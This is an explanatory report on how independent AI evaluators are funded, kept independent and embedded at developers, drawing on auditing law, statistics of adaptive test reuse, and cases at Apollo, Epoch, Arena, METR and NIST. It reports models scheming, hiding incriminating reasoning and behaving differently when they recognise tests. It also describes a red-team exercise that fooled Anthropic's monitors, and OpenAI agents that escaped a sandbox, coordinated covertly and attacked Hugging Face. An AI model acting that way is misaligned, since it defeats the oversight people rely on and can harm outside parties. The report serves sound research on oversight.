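Section 204 of the act requires auditors to tell the audit committee which alternative accounting treatments they have discussed with management and which they prefer. By analogy, an AI evaluator could say that virologists' scores would be a better basis for the threshold than the developer's guess and still certify the result, as long as it didn't set the threshold itself.

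A direct copy of the rule would leave a gap, because it covers only services that a firm provides "contemporaneously with the audit". A developer could end a firm's advisory contract in June and hire the same firm as certifier in July. An AI version would have to set a waiting period for advisers or bar them from certifying any test they had worked on.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moves control over the auditor from management to the company's audit committee, whose members may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. If an AI developer did the same, independent directors would choose the evaluator, rather than the staff who want to release the model. But the company would still pay the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues, writing eleven years after the act, knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives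 of third-party auditors.

It is harder to say whether the ban improved audits. *Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management in the Pre-SOX and Post-SOX Eras* examines companies that bought fewer nonaudit services from their auditors after 2003, when the ban took effect. Before the ban, the companies whose purchases later fell most had made larger accounting adjustments, but only ones that reduced their reported profits. A company can reverse such reductions to raise its profits in a bad year, so the pattern may reflect lenient auditing, though critics of Enron's auditor would have expected adjustments that increased profits.

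### Apollo Research and OpenAI on scheming

The hardest AI case so far concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published joint work on training models not to scheme. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the teams taught versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The first rule bans covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

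Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. On a separate OpenAI test based on typical user conversations, deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns against comparing the two sets of results directly and says it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

OpenAI disclosed that it led most of the model training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis. Apollo also built training environments, the simulated situations in which the models learned the rules. The teams shared the training and test data, and OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the models' hidden reasoning. To keep the test fair, different researchers built the test environments independently, using different methods. OpenAI also announced that it had renewed the partnership.

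Apollo Research was free to publish its own, less flattering account. Its *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) concludes that the method as studied is not sufficient for future models. After the training, o3's reasoning mentioned being tested in 4.5 per cent of samples, up from 2.3, and o4-mini's did so in 5.5 per cent, up from 0.9. The teams also edited o3's reasoning and found fewer covert actions when the reasoning described the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. OpenAI made the same point but also called the result "a significant win".

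Apollo has since evaluated later OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Whether this amounts to self-review depends on how OpenAI trained them. If OpenAI used the joint method or Apollo's training environments, Apollo has been judging, in part, whether its own work succeeded. If OpenAI used neither, Apollo has a milder conflict, which comes from their long partnership and its wish to keep its access. The 2025 announcements don't specify which later models would receive the training or mention payment for the joint work, although Apollo generally asks those it works for to pay a market rate.

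Apollo could argue that building the training environments taught it what scheming looks like, and that an outsider without that experience would miss more. It could also point to its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the news site Transformer. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour, but said that because the model so often recognised tests, these rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". An evaluator that wanted to vindicate its earlier work could have presented the same rates as a success.

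A sceptic could reply that an inconclusive finding also suits the developer, since it doesn't stop a release. The evidence needed for a stronger conclusion may be getting harder to obtain. The 2025 work relied on reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

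Apollo's frankness is good evidence of independence of mind, but independence in appearance requires more. OpenAI could easily help by stating in each system card whether the model's training used environments, data or methods from the organisation that tested it. It could also ask an evaluator that had no part in the 2025 work to run its own scheming tests. That evaluator would know less about scheming, but it would not be judging a method it had helped develop.

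### The charge that evaluators serve developers

Some campaigners who share the evaluators' fear of catastrophic AI think evaluators have ended up helping the developers. Evaluators depend on developers for access and list them as partners. Staff move between evaluators and developers, and many know one another socially. A developer can announce that outsiders have tested its model, and the public may take the evaluators' silence on wider dangers as reassurance.

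The campaigners' deeper complaint is about the burden of proof. Outside testing usually starts from the assumption that a company may release its model unless somebody shows the model is dangerous. The campaigners think the company should have to show the model is safe, and that money spent on evaluators would do more good if it went towards laws that require this.

Apollo responds in its published norms that it won't accept work that would misrepresent its results, and that it wants to prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. Others who defend the evaluators add that legislators cannot require tests that nobody knows how to run. They also point out that the field is small, so an evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a developer would lose much of the available expertise. They say it would be fairer to judge evaluators by their published work than by their personal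 connections.

The defenders are right that laws need experienced evaluators. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be impossible without them. But what an evaluator publishes is weaker evidence of its independence than the defenders suggest, because readers cannot see what it chose not to test or pursue. In Gujarat, the false reports looked normal until somebody repeated the readings.

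The burden of proof is a separate issue from bias, because even an independent evaluator would face the same complaint. It determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Apollo's finding on Astra would not affect the release if the developer may proceed unless the evaluator objects, but it would block the release if the developer needs a certificate first.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

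Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used, $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund and set the conditions for evaluators, who would have a protected way to report interference.

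The best evidence for this idea comes from Gujarat, but it is only partial, because the pool there was combined with random assignment, repeat measurements and, later, pay for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund select evaluators and would penalise companies that retaliate against them, but they don't include routine repeat tests. They also write as if auditing research had settled that financial dependence biases findings, but DeFond and colleagues found no such effect on the most serious warnings. The fund would be closer to what worked in Gujarat if it also paid a second evaluator to rerun a random selection of tests.

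The proposed contribution may also be too small. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their arrangement, or about $200 million a year, which is at least four times as much. Not all of that money will go to tests, but a fund with far less may struggle to attract the same people. Developers could then pay into the fund and still get their most thorough evaluations from firms they hire themselves.

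Control of the fund also matters. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to convene the first members and provide the initial money. If developers also had a strong say in which evaluators qualify, they could exclude a harsh one without having to dismiss it. A fund also can't give evaluators access to a model. A developer could accept the fund's choice of evaluator, then allow it only three days and an ordinary user's account. The fund would therefore need legal backing or the power to refuse a report on those terms.

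Pooled funding does not by itself stop evaluators from reviewing their own work. If the fund had paid Apollo for both the 2025 work and the evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, Apollo would have had the same conflict of interest over its own training environments. But a fund that handles every assignment could record who advised on each test or training method and send someone else to certify the result. It would have several organisations to choose from for the biology test, but for scheming it might have to choose between the evaluator that helped develop the training and one that had never run such a test.

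## What a score proves after repeated feedback

Even an evaluator with no stake in the result can publish a misleading score, without anyone cheating, if the developer has seen earlier scores on the same test. A developer that keeps one version of a model because it scored well, or changes a model in response to its score, is responding partly to luck with that particular set of questions. The final score then overstates the model's ability because it includes that luck.

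### The best of ten versions

Suppose an evaluator has 400 questions, and a model could correctly answer half of all possible questions of this kind. On these 400, it may well get 190 or 210 right instead of 200. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the score and the true pass rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. In about 95 tests out of 100, the score will fall within two standard errors, or 5 points, of the true pass rate. This statistical guarantee applies only if nobody chose the model because of how it did on these questions.

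Now suppose the developer submits ten versions, each with a true pass rate of exactly 50 per cent, and releases the one that scores highest. If the errors in the scores are independent, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, above the true rate, so the released version will score about 53.8 per cent. The chance of overstating the true rate by 5 points or more rises from about 2.5 per cent for a single version to about 22 per cent. The overstatement comes from selecting the highest score, even though the evaluator tested every version correctly.

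Independence is a strong assumption here because ten versions of one model tend to fail the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all their scores, so the developer has smaller differences to select on. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, selection adds only 1.9 points.

On a test of dangerous capability, the developer may prefer a low score, and the bias then pushes the score down instead of up. In the biology case, suppose the model's true pass rate is 62 per cent, so it should answer about 124 of the 200 questions correctly and receive the extra safeguards. A single version would score below 120 by chance about a quarter of the time. If the staff try ten equally capable versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one scores below 120 is about 95 per cent, and the lowest score will average about 113. If the ten differ in their safety training, the staff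 may choose the lowest scorer in good faith, because its training appears to have worked best.

Elicitation has the same problem in reverse. An evaluator who tries ten equally good harnesses and reports the highest score will overstate what the model can do. On a dangerous-capability test, overstating is at least the safer error. The evaluator can correct it by running the best-scoring harness on new questions.

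### When each version depends on the last score

In that example, the developer finished all ten versions before seeing any scores. Developers more often look at a score, change the model and test it again, which statisticians call adaptive use of a test. This can distort the score much more.

Suppose the 400 questions have yes-or-no answers, and a program fills in 100 answer sheets at random. The best sheet will get about 56 per cent right. The program can do better by first reversing every answer on any sheet that scored below half, which raises the average score to about 52 per cent. It then takes the majority answer to each question across the 100 sheets. The combined sheet gets about 65 per cent of the 400 questions right, although the program used only the total scores and would get 50 per cent on new questions.

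Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how fast such errors can grow. If a developer asks for *k* scores on a test with *n* items, and fixes all *k* versions in advance, the largest error grows roughly as √(log *k* ÷ *n*). If each version can depend on earlier scores, the error in the worst case grows as √(*k* ÷ *n*). For 100 scores on 400 items, these formulas give about 11 points and 50 points. They leave out constant factors, so the growth is more informative than the levels. The table shows how many items an evaluator would need to keep the error where 400 items put it for ten scores:

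| Scores the developer sees | Items needed, versions fixed in advance | Items needed, adaptive worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 40,000 |

Most developers are not trying to extract the answers, so the worst case probably overstates what happens in practice. Dwork's team cites Kaggle, which runs data analysis competitions, as evidence that the problem is real. Contestants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one test set. Kaggle then judges their best entries on a second, unused set. The comparison frequently reveals overfitting, meaning that a model has adapted to the quirks of the first set. However, the paper cites individual competitions and doesn't count how many had the problem.

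### A held-out set that survives reuse

The same team, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, tested a possible remedy in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so nothing could predict the label better than a coin toss. They used half the records for training and held out the rest. Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that seemed to correlate with the label in the training half, kept those that also did so in the held-out half, and combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out records because the analyst had already used those records to choose the numbers.

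Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls access to the held-out data. The analyst can do anything with the training data. To check a model, the program compares the model's average scores on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold (about 4 points in the experiment), the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out the held-out score by approaching the threshold in small steps.

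With Thresholdout, the analyst's estimate of the useless predictor's accuracy was correct to within about 4 points. The analyst could still find a real signal when the team planted one in 20 of the 10,000 numbers. In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as only a limited number of those checks reveal overfitting.

An AI evaluator could give the developer a practice set of biology questions, keep a similar set hidden, and answer in the same sparing way. But the proof's constants, taken literally, call for about four million held-out questions to support ten checks at 5-point accuracy and 95 per cent confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and their program worked with 10,000 records and looser settings. Still, nobody is likely to write even 10,000 virology questions.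 The theory also assumes that the items are random draws from one source, which expert-written questions rarely are. The principle of revealing little and keeping count is probably more useful to evaluators than the program.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions but published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

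The size of the benefit is less clear. In the body of the paper, a simulation of 20 private versions raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary of the same section gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions. The real-world trials are easier to interpret. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one of its models. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four rival models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

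Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. It considered the difference between the two copies to be noise because their margins of error overlapped. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as its system could handle.

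Arena has the better argument about the size of the effect. Its figure of 11 points matches the expected gain from picking the best of 50 scores, if each score has a standard error of about 5 points. But pointing to overlapping margins of error doesn't resolve the complaint, because a company that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from that random error. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena, in its first public replies, had not addressed companies picking their best result and hiding the others.

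New votes will remove the luck, but they come from the same kind of visitor, so they can't show whether a company has fitted its model to those visitors' tastes. Private testing also gives companies data they can use to do this. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain is weak evidence about its own leaderboard. That objection to the figure is fair, but the limited benefit on other tasks still suggests that the model mostly got better at the test itself.

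Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including private ones, and to limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena, then called LMArena, issued a milder policy in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Under this policy, a released model's score is "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes, but only if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label and would still get about two thirds of the gain from testing fifty.

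### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Feedback can also reach a developer through a test that outsiders believe the developer cannot see. Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 25.2 per cent, against a previous best of 2 per cent, according to The Decoder. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

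A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to the connection. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying, although they had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to prevent leaks. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that not telling them had been a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

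According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was still finalising 50 of these, for which OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. Epoch planned to use this held-out set to test models on problems whose solutions no developer had, but the set was not ready in time for o3's announced score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

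Epoch AI later got different results for OpenAI's models than OpenAI did. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons unrelated to leaked solutions: OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and it ran 180 problems while Epoch ran 290.

A promise not to train on the problems would not prevent adaptive use. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that OpenAI could test many small experimental models on the problems and keep whatever changes raised the score. There is no public evidence that it did. But if a company ran as many experiments as there are problems, the worst-case formula would no longer limit how large the error could be.

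Epoch has since used the held-out problems to look for signs of overfitting. Tier 4 is the hardest group. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the others from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved among those held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
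| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in the first comparison and no statistically significant difference in the other two. The samples are small, though, and the 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be nearly 25 points, or slightly negative. On Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier. Epoch could check this by testing a model from a company that has never had access to any of the problems. If that model also does better on the held-out problems, they are probably easier.

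Withholding only the solutions also protects a test less as models improve. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Its newer GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on the harder Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the company could presumably use its own models to write most of the missing answers.

A held-out set also doesn't help if its answers are wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that in May 2026 Epoch's AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revision described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent. Keeping a test private protects it from developers, but it also excludes most of the people who might have noticed the mistakes.

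### Blind test data from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that withholds test data from every developer. NIST (2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation as a neutral host. Data providers submit an original dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Evaluation was due to begin in August 2026, at first with very few outside tests and models.

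For the first three tasks, NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials of reading images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 of checking variants in the human genome, and 3,000 of recognising public safety events in images. Having many trials helps a lot. If each of the 10,000 genome trials is either right or wrong, the standard error is at most half a point, and choosing the best of ten versions adds less than 0.8 points.

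NIST also posts the results of every system submitted and names the organisation behind it, which closes the gap that Singh and colleagues found at Chatbot Arena. But the overview sets no limit on how many versions a developer may submit. A developer could still learn from each score and try again, although readers could count the attempts.

Even with blind data and no leaked questions, a judge may favour a model trained on the judge's own answers, as a simulation in ICLR Blogposts suggested.

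NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new tasks or treat a result as an endorsement. None of the first three tasks measures a dangerous ability. Hidden questions mainly prevent inflated scores. A programme that certified models as below a risk threshold would also need to avoid scores that are too low, so its evaluators would have to work hard to elicit each model's full abilities.

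### Which kinds of help use up the guarantee

Dwork and colleagues also provide a simple way to rank kinds of feedback, by counting the possible replies. Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously misjudging any model that the developer chose in advance. If the developer first receives one of two possible replies, it might build either of two models next, and the risk of misjudging the one it builds is at most 2 in 1,000. For the 200-question biology test, the limits are:

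| What the developer learns before the final test | Possible replies | Highest possible risk of a serious misjudgement |
|---|---|---|
| No result | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Whether the score is below 120 | 2 | 2 in 1,000 |
| The number of correct answers | 201 | 201 in 1,000 |
| Which answers were correct | 2²⁰⁰ | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, and the actual harm will usually be much smaller. Each report of "above" or "below" doubles the number of possible histories, so ten reports allow 1,024 histories and push the limit past 100%, where it no longer guarantees anything. If the evaluator stops after first reporting a score above the threshold, only 11 histories are possible and the risk is at most 11 in 1,000.

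Advice on method doesn't weaken the guarantee if the evaluator gives it before anyone has seen a score. Suggestions about the type of question, the tools or the threshold don't reveal how a model did on the final questions. METR gave OpenAI much of its advice on gpt-oss this way. The evaluator still has to avoid hinting at the contents of a held-out set. If a third of the hidden questions are about cell culture, for example, telling the developer to concentrate on that topic reveals something about the set. It would be safer for someone else to write the hidden questions after the advice has ended.

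Even reasonable corrections can bias the result if they are made after scoring. If the model scores 118 out of 200 and the evaluator rechecks the answer key only for questions the model got wrong, corrections can only raise the score, while rechecking only those it got right could only lower it. A plan fixed in advance could instead require virologists to review all 200 questions without seeing the model's answers.

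Item-level feedback weakens the guarantee fastest, but developers have good reason to want it, because they can't easily fix a dangerous answer without knowing which question produced it. They may then train the model to refuse just those questions, so the score falls while the model can still help with similar ones.

An evaluator with 400 questions could share full results on 200 of them, retire those 200, and certify the model on the rest. This raises the standard error from 2.5 to 3.5 points, but the final score would again have the ordinary guarantee, provided the two halves don't contain near-copies of the same questions. If the developer sees that score and then wants another version certified, the evaluator will need new questions or will have to disclose how often the developer has seen results from the old ones.

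## Evaluators who stay with a developer over time

An outside evaluator usually has to take a developer's word for how many versions of a model it tried and how often it saw their scores. An evaluator working in the developer's office could check both in the test logs. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders that kind of access.

### What an evaluator can see from inside

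In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper led by AI governance researchers at GovAI, compares their access to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices on the developer's laptops, so sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

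The word "embedded" refers to evaluators' access, not how long they stay. Two people with full access for a week are embedded, but their work is closer to a single consultation than to longitudinal consulting.

An evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model before release misses several things that someone inside the company could see. Developers use their most capable models, including some they never plan to release, to write code, run experiments and train other models. The danger from such a model depends partly on what the company allows it to do, who monitors it and what happens after an alarm.

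Models also change during training. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A model can later stop writing such thoughts down, or learn to phrase them innocently, so the finished version may show no trace of a problem that was visible halfway through training.

Staff who run a safety system know things that nobody has written down, and they may tell an evaluator about worries they haven't raised with their managers. They may also censor themselves, or hold sensitive conversations where the evaluator can't hear or read them. Staff will probably talk more freely to an evaluator they have known for longer, but the longer relationship also makes it harder for the evaluator to stay detached.

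An evaluator who stays with the developer adds less for the biology test, because anyone with access to the finished model can ask it the 200 questions. They would mainly learn how the score had changed over time.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee acted as a misbehaving model and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

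METR noted, however, that unlike a person, who can plan in private, models at the time did their hard thinking in written reasoning that a company could read. If the monitors had also covered the employee's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that those models would find it very hard to do what the employee did.

The exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR thought some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that the access mattered. Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

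Still, this was one person examining part of one company's monitoring, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR's public report describes no procedure for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix something. The quick repair is encouraging, but an obvious bug is easy to fix, so the repair is little evidence of how a company would respond to a recommendation that delayed a release.

### Six days at OpenAI

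The second case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August to investigate the incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. Around 700 of them joined an attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

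The investigators received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way probably overrepresents the worst behaviour. For the third visit, OpenAI added almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. On that visit, the team also discovered that a term it had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR would have published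 findings based on a narrower sample, with at least one misunderstanding.

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. These terms kept METR from examining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. METR also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers as well.

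There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR found that these agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and it expected that other errors remained.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the scope and terms, but METR could tell readers whether it thought something important was missing. METR also disclosed in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies and knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It admits that these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

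Few evaluators have been so frank about this. The pressure METR describes came from the need to be invited back, which an evaluator would feel on its first visit. The team was there for only six days, so the pressure didn't come from a long stay or from friendships with the staff.

### What the companies promised and what they have done

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the first of the September commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then committed his company to employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies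 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has since carried out the main part of its promise. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

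METR's terms at Anthropic are better than those it had at OpenAI. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

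The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

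For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it described in October. The work may have started under an earlier agreement. Either way, the reader again has to trust METR's judgement, but is now told openly how much is missing.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

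Accenture's role is less clear. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it said many details were still undecided and no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI has followed through to a lesser extent. METR's *Updates* record that in October one METR employee and one Redwood employee published the results of three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, which found a number of new vulnerabilities. This testing lasted longer than the summer investigation and looked for weaknesses before they caused harm. But like that investigation, it was temporary, and METR's list, which runs to 5 November, includes no permanent team at OpenAI.

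Even a permanent team might achieve little if it lacks access or resources, or if its findings carry little weight in decisions, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns. Six people with laptops have better access and resources than most evaluators have ever had. Outsiders won't learn whether the team's findings can delay a model until those findings are bad.

### Duration, timing, publication and escalation

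*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out the choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make before such work begins. Four of them determine how the relationship develops over time:

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A fixed period; until the evaluator has completed agreed tests; continuous | Continuous |
| **Timing of reviews** | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Constant presence, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
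| **Publication** | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| **Escalation of serious findings** | No set route; a senior employee responsible for safety; the board or another oversight body; a government body | The senior employee first, then the board, with a route to government as the practice matures |

The case for continuous assessment rests largely on the flaws of the alternatives. A fixed period makes costs predictable, but nobody knows how long a review will need until it has started, as the OpenAI investigation showed. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may wait until it expects favorable results. Scheduled reviews give it time to improve appearances beforehand. Reviews triggered by certain events depend on the developer reporting those events, and surprise visits are hard to arrange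 when each visitor needs vetting, a laptop and supervision.

An evaluator who already works inside the developer avoids most of these problems, and can also check months later whether a repair still works. The main drawback is that qualified evaluators are scarce, and anyone stationed permanently at one developer can't test another's models. The GovAI team accepts that periodic reviews could be enough where a company's systems change slowly, but expects such cases to be uncommon. Until there are enough evaluators, it would accept repeated reviews of flexible length.

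This argument is strongest for the paper's main subject, the risks from a developer's own use of AI. Agents can gain new permissions at any time, so a clean report from March is weak evidence of safety in June. The argument is weaker for the biology test, which measures one version of a model. If the model doesn't change, its score won't either, unless somebody finds a better way to elicit its capabilities.

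The quarterly report would cover the scope of the work, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish its own plan in response, with reasons for anything it declined. OpenAI gave no public reasons for eight of the gpt-oss recommendations it did not act on, and such a plan would have supplied them. A quarterly schedule would also match California's SB 53, which by default requires developers to report on risks from internal use every three months.

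The exit clause, one option in the paper, would undo much of this by letting the developer block the findings, so that readers learned only the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let that company advertise its openness after a bad report. The GovAI team recommends guaranteeing that developers cannot block publication, which is safer.

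### When a resident evaluator becomes an adviser

A resident evaluator that keeps a running list of recommendations is giving the developer advice, and it eventually has to judge what the developer did with that advice. Suppose an evaluator has worked inside the company in the biology case since January.

In March the evaluator reads the test logs and reports that the score of 104 may be too low, because the scoring program counts the model's 14 refusals as wrong answers. So far the evaluator has only judged the test.

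The staff then ask what they should do. The evaluator could reply that it needs to see how the model scores when it doesn't refuse, and leave the method to them. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators do this. But the evaluator sits in the next room and has a good idea of what would work, and keeping quiet could delay everyone by a week. It recommends a short round of extra training to stop the refusals, which makes it an adviser.

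In April the staff carry out the training and repeat the test. The model refuses nothing and gets 112 answers right, still below the threshold of 120. The evaluator has to decide whether the fix worked. The extra training may have damaged the model's knowledge of biology, in which case 112 also understates what the model knew before. A new evaluator would probably ask the staff to compare the two versions on harmless biology questions. The evaluator that proposed the training is more likely to assume that it worked, which is the self-review threat.

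By September the company has a new model. The same training stops it from refusing, but its answers become vague. The evaluator now has to tell the company that the method it gave them no longer works and that they need to redo the test just before a release, which is harder after working beside them for nine months.

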